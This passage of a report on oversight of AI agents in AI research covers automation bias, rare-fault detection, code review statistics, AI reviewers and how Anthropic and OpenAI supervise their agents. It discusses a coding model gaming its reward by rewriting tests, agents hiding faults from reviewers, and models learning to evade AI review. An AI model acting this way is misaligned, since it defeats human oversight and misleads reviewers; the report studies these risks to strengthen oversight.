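Experience helped in both studies. In the aneurysm study it protected the senior readers completely, though each percentage comes from only 30 readings. It helped much less in the mammography study, where the senior readers' accuracy still fell by 37 points. A manager could hardly have told the three groups of mammogram readers apart when every suggestion was right.

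The mammography figures probably overstate the harm to expect in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying them to clinical practice because the AI was simulated. Every reading also came with a suggestion, so the gap reflects both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from incorrect ones. A simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals did include an unaided baseline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect support lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline. The same review reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check independently.

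Of these studies, the closest to a researcher reading an agent's memo is a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. It involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

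Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference averaged 14 points across all six cases (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three cases with planted errors, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. The physicians were free to ignore the model, and their training had prepared them for its mistakes. However, the trial was small, and a source that is wrong half the time is far less reliable than a current model.

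Unlike gauges and heat maps, fluent text may give reviewers a false sense of understanding. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites work in which people who received fluent help from language models had a strong sense of understanding but learned the least. A reviewer's sense that they understood a memo is therefore weak evidence that they did.

### Rare faults

Half the recommendations in the Pakistani trial were wrong, as were 30 per cent of those in the main set of the mammography experiment. Serious faults in agents' work are presumably much rarer, which makes each one harder to find.

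Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools, a task resembling baggage screening. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did, even though the pictures were no harder. After a long run of pictures without tools, people give up sooner and want more evidence before they report one.

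The effect also appears outside the psychology laboratory. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic over nine months. The clinic's radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

In the earlier example of two reviewers, 20 changes in 1,000 were harmful, close to the rate at which Wolfe's volunteers did badly. Suppose a laboratory had measured Reviewer A's 60 per cent detection rate on a test set in which half the changes were faulty. If A's detection rate then fell in the same proportion as the volunteers' did, from 93 to 70 per cent, A would catch about 45 per cent of the harmful changes in daily work, or 9 out of 20 instead of 12. The exact figure means little, because reviewing code differs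 from examining pictures, but a test with many more faults than normal work may overstate how well a reviewer will detect them in practice.

An AI reviewer that works before the human can make the problem worse. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that AI triage subconsciously shifts a radiologist's threshold by changing the proportion of cancers in their list. Similarly, if a laboratory's AI reviewer removes most faulty changes, its human reviewers get a queue that has fewer faults and is duller to review. The combined system may well catch more faults than the humans did alone, but the humans will probably catch a smaller share of the faults that reach them. Planting known defects in the queue is one way to keep that share up.

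### 1.2 seconds a claim

The participants in these experiments were trying to do the task. But an organisation can arrange the work so that nobody really tries, and this can show up in logs.

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PXDX, a system at the American health insurer Cigna. The software checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those for which Cigna would pay for the treatment, and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed the denials, often in batches. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to process 50 at a time.

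Cigna disputed the account. It described PXDX as a simple tool for speeding up the payment of routine claims, and said that the reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. That may be a fair defence of the software, since most of the automatic matches could have been correct, but it doesn't justify the doctors' signatures, because nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. The doctors had the expertise and the formal authority to refuse, and the files existed, but they lacked time and the process gave them no reason to open a file.

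At that speed, the doctors couldn't have looked at any evidence besides the software's output, so they weren't showing automation bias, which means weighing such output too heavily against other evidence. Training wouldn't fix this kind of nominal approval. An employer has to change the quota or admit that the decision is automatic.

### What reduces the bias

Some of the best evidence is for accountability, though its effect depends on what people are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students perform the flight task expecting to justify their performance afterwards. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds, but accountability for other aspects of the task didn't have this effect. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified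 targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. The less reliable aid led to more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

The result with professionals is weaker. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on their pilots, performance didn't change significantly. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, though careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. The easiest step for a laboratory is to check what its reviewers are already accountable for. Reviewers whose manager asks each week how many pull requests they cleared are accountable for speed.

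Another approach is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such designs, which they called cognitive forcing, on 199 people. In one, participants made their own decision first; in others they had to wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance significantly compared with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation from the start. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a laboratory that chose its review software by user ratings would probably pick a design that does less to prevent rubber-stamping.

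Deciding first can also make people stubborn. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI assistant. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. In the notation of the two-reviewer example, both *h* and *f* rose, so a laboratory that adopts this method needs to measure both.

Requiring reviewers to justify their decisions is hard to separate from holding them accountable, because the accountable students in the 2000 experiment expected to have to justify theirs. The requirement should cover approvals as well as refusals. Otherwise approving is easier than refusing, which is the concern Sterz and colleagues had about override reports.

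Having the AI explain its answers is less promising. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An agent's explanation makes checking easier if it points to the line where the tests are stored, but not if it gives three fluent paragraphs on why partial credit works. Simple warnings can't be relied on either. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable, and experts were not immune.

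### When people trust machines too little

A large body of research finds the opposite failing, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including errors, became less willing to rely on it than on a human, even when they had seen it do better. Medical Economics reports that algorithm aversion appears in roughly 75 per cent of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people often preferred advice from an algorithm to that from a person, while experienced professionals discounted the algorithm's advice and became less accurate as a result.

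These findings conflict less than they seem to. In aversion experiments, people usually choose whether to rely on an algorithm, often after seeing it make mistakes. In automation bias experiments, researchers give busy people the aid and record what they do. A sceptical attitude is therefore poor evidence of careful review. A senior researcher might say that agents can't be trusted with experimental design, then later approve an agent's design between two meetings.

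Aversion can make outcomes worse by leading a person to overrule a better judge. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The medical reference service Epocrates reports that in these experiments, collaboration improved results when the human was the better performer and worsened them when the AI was. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an example from a trial with 50 American physicians. Physicians with a language model scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74, an insignificant difference, while the model on its own scored 16 points above the physicians without it.

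This is a serious argument against adding human approval everywhere. If an agent already chooses training settings better than its supervisor, a supervisor who adjusts each one will probably make them worse. However, most of these experiments measure average performance over many decisions, whereas oversight of AI research is largely meant to catch a few bad ones. A supervisor who slightly worsens a thousand ordinary choices but stops one corrupted training run could be well worth having. The sensible response is to reserve human involvement for decisions a person is likely to improve, and to check whether they do improve them.

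### Which findings apply to researchers and their agents

AI researchers almost certainly make commission errors too. Students, pilots, radiologists and physicians have all made them, with aids ranging from a simple alarm to a language model, and there is no sign that AI researchers are different. Familiarity with AI is not enough to prevent these errors, since physicians with 20 hours of training still made them. The size of the effect is much less certain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so a laboratory can't use a figure from mammography in a risk assessment.

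The findings on divided attention also apply to AI research. Complacency appears when other work competes with monitoring, and a researcher running three agents has that problem all day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people who must answer one permission request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. The evidence on skill loss is thinner, but Bainbridge's point about generations fits the field uncomfortably well. Today's senior researchers learned to recognise a failing training run by looking after many runs themselves, while their successors may have read only agents' reports.

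AI researchers have some advantages over the people in these studies. The students at the simulator had seconds to respond and the physicians had about 12 minutes a case, while a researcher can spend an afternoon on an important change, run the code, try to break it and ask a colleague. The evidence that people check more when checking is easy should also help laboratories, because software is unusually easy to test compared with a shadow on an X-ray.

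Other conditions are worse for reviewers of automated research than for the participants in these studies. The students had gauges that were always accurate, and the radiologists looked at the same image that the AI had supposedly read. A researcher reviewing a week of an agent's work didn't write the code or watch the experiment, and may have only the logs, charts and summaries that the agent produced. Long tasks add to the problem, since a wrong assumption on the first day can affect everything the reviewer sees on the fifth. Radiologists also eventually learn from biopsies whether they were right, but a flaw in a training recipe may never be discovered.

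Experimenters also choose their planted errors without trying to outwit the participants. A misaligned agent could put a fault where it expects reviewers not to look, and a model trained to earn approval might come to put faults there without any plan to deceive. Studies of programmers reviewing code are closer to the researcher's situation than cockpit studies are, but ordinary bugs aren't deliberately hidden either. The detection rates from all this work are therefore better read as measures of how well reviewers do when nothing is trying to get errors past them.

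## What people and AI reviewers catch in AI-written work

In code review, a practice much older than coding agents, someone other than the author reads a pull request, comments on particular lines, and approves it or asks for changes. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study of three open-source projects in which more participation in review predicted fewer defects after release. They also cite a 2013 study in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main difficulty. Agents add to that difficulty by giving reviewers more to understand.

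### Review in open-source AI projects

The leading laboratories keep most of their code private, but many AI developers work in public on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 GitHub projects from 224 organisations. They included all the public projects of 179 AI developers and only the AI projects of 45 broader organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they detected no AI-written pull requests, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

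AI coding tools often leave a signature in a project's history, submit work from their own accounts or give their branches recognisable names. By the second quarter of 2026, 17 per cent of pull requests had such traces. The true share of pull requests involving AI is higher, because some tools leave no trace by default and some ways of merging code erase the traces. The group without detected AI use therefore contains some AI-written work.

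A pull request counted as reviewed if a person other than the author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. The table's figures for lines and comments per pull request are the study's monthly totals divided by the number of reviewed pull requests.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests with a human review | 77.5% | 78.8% | 71.2% |
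| The same, weighted by contributors | 70–74% | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Lines changed per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Throughout the study, people reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests in which no AI use was detected. The rate for AI-written ones was usually lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests. So the lower rate probably comes from some projects that merge a lot of AI-written code and have few people to review it. It doesn't show that reviewers in general let AI-written work through more easily.

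Bodkin and colleagues separately counted 42 "fleet" accounts, each of which merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters studied. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 but only 20 per cent in June 2026. Over the same period, fleet pull requests, the least reviewed kind, rose from 4.7 to 15.2 per cent of all merged pull requests. The study defined fleet accounts by volume alone, so some may run simple scripts rather than AI agents. The fall in review was also much smaller among projects active in every quarter studied, where people still reviewed 44 per cent of fleet pull requests in June 2026.

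### Longer changes, slightly fewer comments

The number of comments per thousand lines fell much further than the review rate. By June 2026 it was 36 per cent of its early-2024 level for AI-written pull requests and 46 per cent for the others. The figures for the 332 projects active throughout were 36 and 52 per cent, so new projects don't explain the decline. Bodkin and colleagues think it suggests that reviewers are paying less attention.

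Most of the decline in comments per thousand lines comes from longer pull requests. Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments per pull request, but a typical reviewed pull request had 65 per cent more lines if it showed no sign of AI and more than twice as many if it did. If comments per pull request had stayed at 1.45, the rate per thousand lines would still have fallen to 61 per cent of its old level for pull requests with no sign of AI and 47 per cent for the others.

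That could still mean less attention. Someone who reads twice as much code equally carefully should find about twice as much to comment on, unless the code has become cleaner. The data can't separate these explanations, because comments are a weak proxy for attention. A careful reviewer could read and run the whole scoring program, find nothing wrong and leave no comments, while a careless one could overlook the folder of editable tests but leave five comments about variable names. The count also omits the summary that reviewers write at the end and anything they discuss in meetings or chats. If an AI reviewer has already pointed out the obvious problems, people have less to add. And the line count includes software-generated files, which nobody would normally read.

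Even among ordinary pull requests, only 20 to 26 per cent received any comment on a specific line, so a typical approval leaves no record of what the reviewer thought. The study also did not measure how many faults reviewers caught or missed, so it gives neither *h*, the share of harmful changes that reviewers reject, nor *f*, the share of sound changes that they reject. Its firmest result is that people still review about as large a share of pull requests as before, but each approval covers far more code.

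### What engineers understand of the code they approve

Researchers can use surveys to ask about the understanding that public records don't show. Kerner (2026) reports on one such survey in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the survey. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if people believe human reviewers can't keep up.

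Eighty-two per cent of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58 per cent said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11 per cent mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 26 per cent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

Reviewers may only need to understand the intent of a change to a settings page, not every detail. That would not have been enough to catch the fault in the coding model's reward, because the intent was sound and the fault was in two or three lines. Reviewers therefore need to know which changes to read more closely, but 68 per cent of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know this. Only 18 per cent said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system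 and how much damage it could do.

Respondents may misjudge their own understanding, and people who struggle with review may be keener to answer a survey about it. Kerner also reports a weakness that depends less on self-assessment, which is that 24 per cent of respondents said their organisations tracked no measure of code review. Only 22 per cent said their organisations tracked the defects that reached users, so most of these organisations would struggle to tell Reviewer A from Reviewer B. More of them, 30 per cent, tracked how much AI processing they were using.

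A randomised trial gives firmer evidence that AI help can reduce understanding. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin gave 52 software developers programming tasks that required a library none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 50 per cent on average and the other group 67. The gap was widest on debugging (finding out why code fails), which is the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The AI group finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

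People who asked the assistant conceptual questions, or had it explain the code it produced, did better on the quiz than those who only had it write the code. Shen and Tamkin didn't assign people to these habits, so the better scorers may have been more curious or capable to begin with. The trial also tested people learning something new over a short session, not senior researchers reviewing familiar systems. It applies most directly to a common case in automated research, where the person who asked an agent for the code is also the first to judge it. That person can't assume they learned how the code works just because they were there while the agent wrote it.

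### How supervision changes with experience

People who use agents for months change how they supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off these requests in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent.

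Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns (a turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops), compared with about 9 per cent for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets the increase as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and instead watch for problems.

The figures can also be read less favourably. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Interruptions aren't always corrections, either. When Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Other users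 had already got what they needed. Users with 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from the rest at the start. As with OpenAI's intervention figures, nobody knows how often users should have stopped the agent but didn't.

Humans were less involved in harder work. On the service that other companies use to build on Claude, 87 per cent of agent actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex ones. This is probably partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Complex tasks may also come from experienced users, who delegate more.

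At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions could mean that the agent needed less help or that people had stopped looking closely. The rising success rate favours the first explanation, at least for ordinary failures, but a fault that made the results look better would have counted as a success.

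Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic acknowledges that most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but sees the figure as a sign that manual review can become habitual. The rate alone doesn't show this, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent if that share of commands were harmless. Anthropic's stronger evidence is its statement that automatic checking matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic sells the product, but the result is plausible because most people can give little thought to their hundredth prompt.

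### Designs that wear the supervisor out

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi blame much of this on how developers design agents. They argue that current designs put the agent's needs first and that the resulting work makes the person less able to supervise.

An agent's user has to get their own work done while guarding against the agent's mistakes. To catch those mistakes, they have to follow the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it chooses, the settings it gives them and its exchanges with other agents. This material arrives faster than anyone can read it, and parts of it change or disappear. When the agent requests permission to run a command, the user needs to remember the plan, what the agent has already done and what state it has left things in to answer properly, and the interface does little to help.

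So people take shortcuts. In research cited by Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, but the second would have failed with the coding model that earned full marks by rewriting the tests. Bainbridge's irony applies here too, because the less often an agent needs help, the less its user knows about the code when it does.

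Developers often train models on people's reactions, which also risks creating a feedback loop. If tired users approve work they haven't understood, training can reward whatever got it approved, such as confident summaries and tidy plans, and later models may get even better at producing them.

The argument draws on studies of many kinds of automation and on developers' accounts of their own experience, so some of its steps are better supported than others. Badly timed prompts are clearly a design problem. The volume of material is only partly a design problem, because even a perfect interface couldn't make a week of an agent's work readable in ten minutes. Anthropic's interruption data suggest that some users adapt to these designs without giving up. But Mitchell and colleagues are right that telling people to check more carefully won't fix software that makes checking so hard. Anthropic's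 *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges the same problem with permission prompts, and notes that users can avoid it by turning off all the prompts, which it describes as unsafe in most situations.

### Judging research ideas

Judging whether a research proposal is any good is harder than checking whether code runs, and people do it in the decide and design phases, before there are any results.

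*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 per cent 19 times out of 20, so the best model did barely better than could be expected from luck. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. Two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra, among the strongest public models, scored below chance, so being very good at writing code had evidently not made these models good at judging research proposals.

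If the human figure is right, an expert would disagree with the labels on nearly one pair in four. Nobody carried out all the proposals to see which worked, so the labels are also opinions, and a model that disagreed with them could occasionally be right.

Anthropic found that models did better on a narrower kind of judgement. For *When AI builds itself*, its researchers collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had made a wrong choice about what to do next, for example while investigating why a training run kept crashing. They showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the person or the AI had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time, and the later Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. Selecting moments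 when people had made mistakes put them at a disadvantage, so the figures are better evidence of progress between models than of how models compare with people.

The results of the two tests are compatible. A poor step in an investigation usually becomes apparent within hours, and models can learn from that feedback, but a poor safety proposal may look reasonable for years. For now, then, an AI reviewer's opinion of a proposal is a weak check on the person who approves it, even if the same system is excellent at finding bugs in the resulting code.

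### What AI reviewers catch in code

An AI reviewer reads a pull request, comments on possible faults and can often run the code to check for them. Anthropic has one read every proposed change to its codebase before merging. The company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service, and found that the AI reviewer would have caught about a third before they reached users.

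Catching a third is more impressive than it sounds, because the company's existing checks had missed these bugs. In the earlier example, Reviewer A let 8 of 20 harmful changes through. A second reviewer that caught a third of those would leave five or six. But the figure covers only bugs that caused an incident on a public website, where failures are noticeable. A flaw in a training recipe might never cause an incident. Anthropic also didn't report a false alarm rate, so the figure estimates *h* but not *f*.

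OpenAI also has a model review every internal pull request. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes how the reviewer was designed. It reports that a reviewer that could read the whole codebase and run code caught more critical problems, and raised fewer false alarms, than one that saw only the changed lines. That makes sense for faults like the editable tests, since the lines that read the folder look harmless unless the reviewer also knows who can write to it.

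They also chose to let some bugs through. Recall is the share of real bugs that a reviewer flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real bugs. Trębacz and colleagues favoured precision, because developers ignore a tool that keeps interrupting them for nothing. In their formula, a comment is worth making if this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

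Suppose checking a comment takes half an hour, a false alarm wastes another hour, and catching the bug would save ten hours. The comment is worth making if it has at least a 14 per cent chance of being right. If the bug could spoil a training run and cost a thousand hours, a 0.15 per cent chance is enough. A reviewer with settings suited to everyday code would therefore withhold many comments that someone responsible for a training run would want to see. Trębacz and colleagues let teams adjust the balance between false alarms and missed bugs for each project, so teams can fix this if someone thinks to do it.

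In use, the OpenAI reviewer comments on 36 per cent of pull requests written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. Authors change the code in response to 46 per cent of those comments, compared with 53 per cent of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues also report fewer cases of merged code later needing a bug fix. These are good signs, but an author's response is an imperfect test of whether a comment was right. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) described dismissing several comments as wrong, then discovering after an hour's work that the AI had been right. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain.

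Trębacz also reported that people were starting to treat the AI's approval as proof that code was safe. This is especially risky with a reviewer tuned for precision, because it leaves out some of the possible problems it detects. Kerner reports that 74 per cent of respondents in the LeadDev survey said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Those checks protect against false alarms but not against bugs the tool misses, which are like the omission errors in the flight simulator.

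### When the writer and the reviewer think alike

A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40 per cent of harmful changes. If their misses are independent, both miss a given change 16 per cent of the time, so about 3 of 20 harmful changes get through. If they always miss the same ones, 8 get through and the second reviewer has added nothing. For two reviewers who each miss a share *m*, the share that both miss is:

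*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. At a correlation of 0.5, both reviewers miss the same 28 per cent of changes, or between 5 and 6 out of 20. This removes much of the benefit of the second review, even though each reviewer's own miss rate is unchanged.

The same applies when a model reviews code written by a similar model. Models trained on similar data in similar ways may make the same wrong assumption about how some piece of software behaves, so the reviewer can then pass the writer's mistake as correct. An agent that treats it as normal to keep tests in a writable folder probably won't flag one during review.

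AI agents commonly review their own code. In the LeadDev survey, 47 per cent of respondents said their organisations relied on agents to do this. OpenAI uses the same underlying model as both writer and reviewer. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher with the pseudonym roon, who wrote in 2026 that staff had no real choice but to ask another copy of the company's Astra model to read the first copy's output.

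Direct evidence on how much this weakens review is limited. The best evidence from inside a laboratory comes from Trębacz and colleagues, who tested their reviewer on known bugs from OpenAI's codebase with varying amounts of computation. At every level, it found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and its performance on Codex-written code dropped faster as computation decreased. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if Codex avoids the easy mistakes and leaves only subtle ones. People had already confirmed all the bugs in the test, so it couldn't include faults that both the model and its users miss. Trębacz and colleagues conclude from the comment rates that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both kinds of code, but admit that they have no clean way to measure this.

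Research outside coding shows that models do make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Using another company's model as the reviewer is still sensible, but it may help less than expected. The 60 per cent figure can't be used as *r* in the formula, because exam questions differ from pull requests and agreeing on a wrong answer isn't the same as failing to notice a bug.

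Anthropic's 2026 retrospective credits the company's AI reviewer with catching mistakes that engineers had missed in their own code, so the one-third figure mainly measures how well Claude reviews code written by people. Claude now writes most of the code at Anthropic. A laboratory in that position needs a separate figure for faults that its own agents introduce, because the two may not be equal.

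Shared blind spots don't require bad intent, but the writer could also learn to get past the reviewer, which would be worse. Trębacz warns that models might come to write code that avoids detection, and that using one model to both write and review code increases the risk. Rewarding a model for passing review could encourage this even if nobody intended it. The reviewer would then comment less often, and the team would probably conclude that the code was improving.

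### What remains for the person who approves

AI review is worth having despite these problems. It reads every line of every pull request, doesn't tire after half an hour and has already caught bugs that skilled engineers missed. Its comments can tell a human reviewer where to look, so that finding the writable test folder takes a short check instead of a long search. It can also save time by removing simple faults before a person looks, unless the organisation uses that time to send the same person more pull requests.

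An AI reviewer can't replace a person's own understanding of the code. Someone who approves a change because the reviewer found no problems knows only that it found none. They couldn't explain how a passed test becomes a point in the coding model's reward, or recognise later that the reward was rising for the wrong reason. The reviewer's comments can help people who want to learn how the code works, but they still have to do the learning themselves. The better scorers in Shen and Tamkin's trial may have used their assistant this way. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing that understanding by having contributors explain their work to auditors.

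Software can block a merge automatically, but it can't give a person authority. A manager can overrule the block or switch it off, and the employer decides whether a researcher may hold back a large training run.

AI review can improve the team's discrimination without improving the person's. If a human's decisions always match the AI's, the two have identical values of *h* and *f*, and the human adds no detection, however good those values are. A person adds detection only by rejecting harmful work that the AI has passed, and a laboratory can find out whether that happens only by measuring the person's decisions separately from the AI's.

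## How AI laboratories supervise their agents now

Anthropic and OpenAI publish more about how much work their agents do than about how well people check it. Their publications mix measurements, company policy and remarks by employees. It helps to distinguish these because outsiders can ask how a company made a measurement, whereas a policy only describes what should happen and a remark describes how the work looked to one person.

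### Anthropic: who writes the code and who approves it

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. According to an October securities filing, which the news site Infobae covered, the share was above 90 per cent in September. The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the filing gave a multiple of over 45 for the third quarter.

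Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. But more lines still mean more code to review. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need 22.5 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same pace. Some of the extra code is surely repetitive, and an AI reviewer reads every change before it merges. Even so, a human approval at Anthropic can't involve as much reading as it did two years ago.

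Human code review has become the constraint on Anthropic's output, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is mildly reassuring, because a backlog can only form if changes have to wait for review. It also gives managers a strong reason to want quicker approvals, since any time saved on review speeds up everything else.

Anthropic now relies less on approving agents' individual actions and more on limiting the damage an agent could do. *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that the company routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, an idea it would have rejected a year earlier. It also calls step-by-step permission requests fallible because of approval fatigue. Containment, such as restricting which systems an agent can reach, works even when nobody is paying attention. But it doesn't help when an agent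 does bad work within its permissions, as the agent that wrote the coding model's scoring program did.

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code sessions succeed. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Staff corrected Claude, redirected it or took over from it less and less often. A Claude model judges the sessions and counts one as a success if the agent clearly did the task without needing corrections, so a session with unnoticed errors can still count as a success.

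Some of an agent's successes are easier to trust because a person can check them directly. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, which would normally take two or three days. Whoever approved the fix could see that the crash happened only when the flag was on.

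At the other extreme, people only chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules in a safety research project that Anthropic published in April 2026. The agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0 per cent, if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, to 100 per cent, if it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers scored about 23 per cent in a week, while the agents scored 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A supervisor who looked only at the score couldn't have known this and would have greatly overestimated the result.

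### How much of the research Claude leads

In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. It classed none of the work as fully autonomous. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a definition of "leading" that closely matches level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. The index weights tasks by human working time, so a quick decision to start a large training run counts for very little, even though it may be the decision that most needs human involvement.

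The index also relies on ratings by Claude. The 26 per cent would be too high if Claude overrated its own part in the work, and too low if it credited people with decisions they had merely accepted. The second error would be worse for anyone judging oversight, because it would count nominal approval as human leadership. Having people rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings would help show which error is more common.

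Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers the company's ability to oversee agents on its systems and intervene in what they do. The measures include how many agents run, how the company monitors them and how often it blocks an action. These figures are useful, especially if the company repeats the measurements, because a sudden change would be a reason to investigate. But a count of blocked actions, like a reviewer's rejection rate, doesn't separate harmful actions from harmless ones. When software does the blocking, the count also doesn't measure what people do to supervise the agents.

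In Anthropic's own example of a handover, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, this is control, because the engineer decides before the change takes effect. The quality of that decision depends on whether the engineer looks at anything besides Claude's account of its tests.

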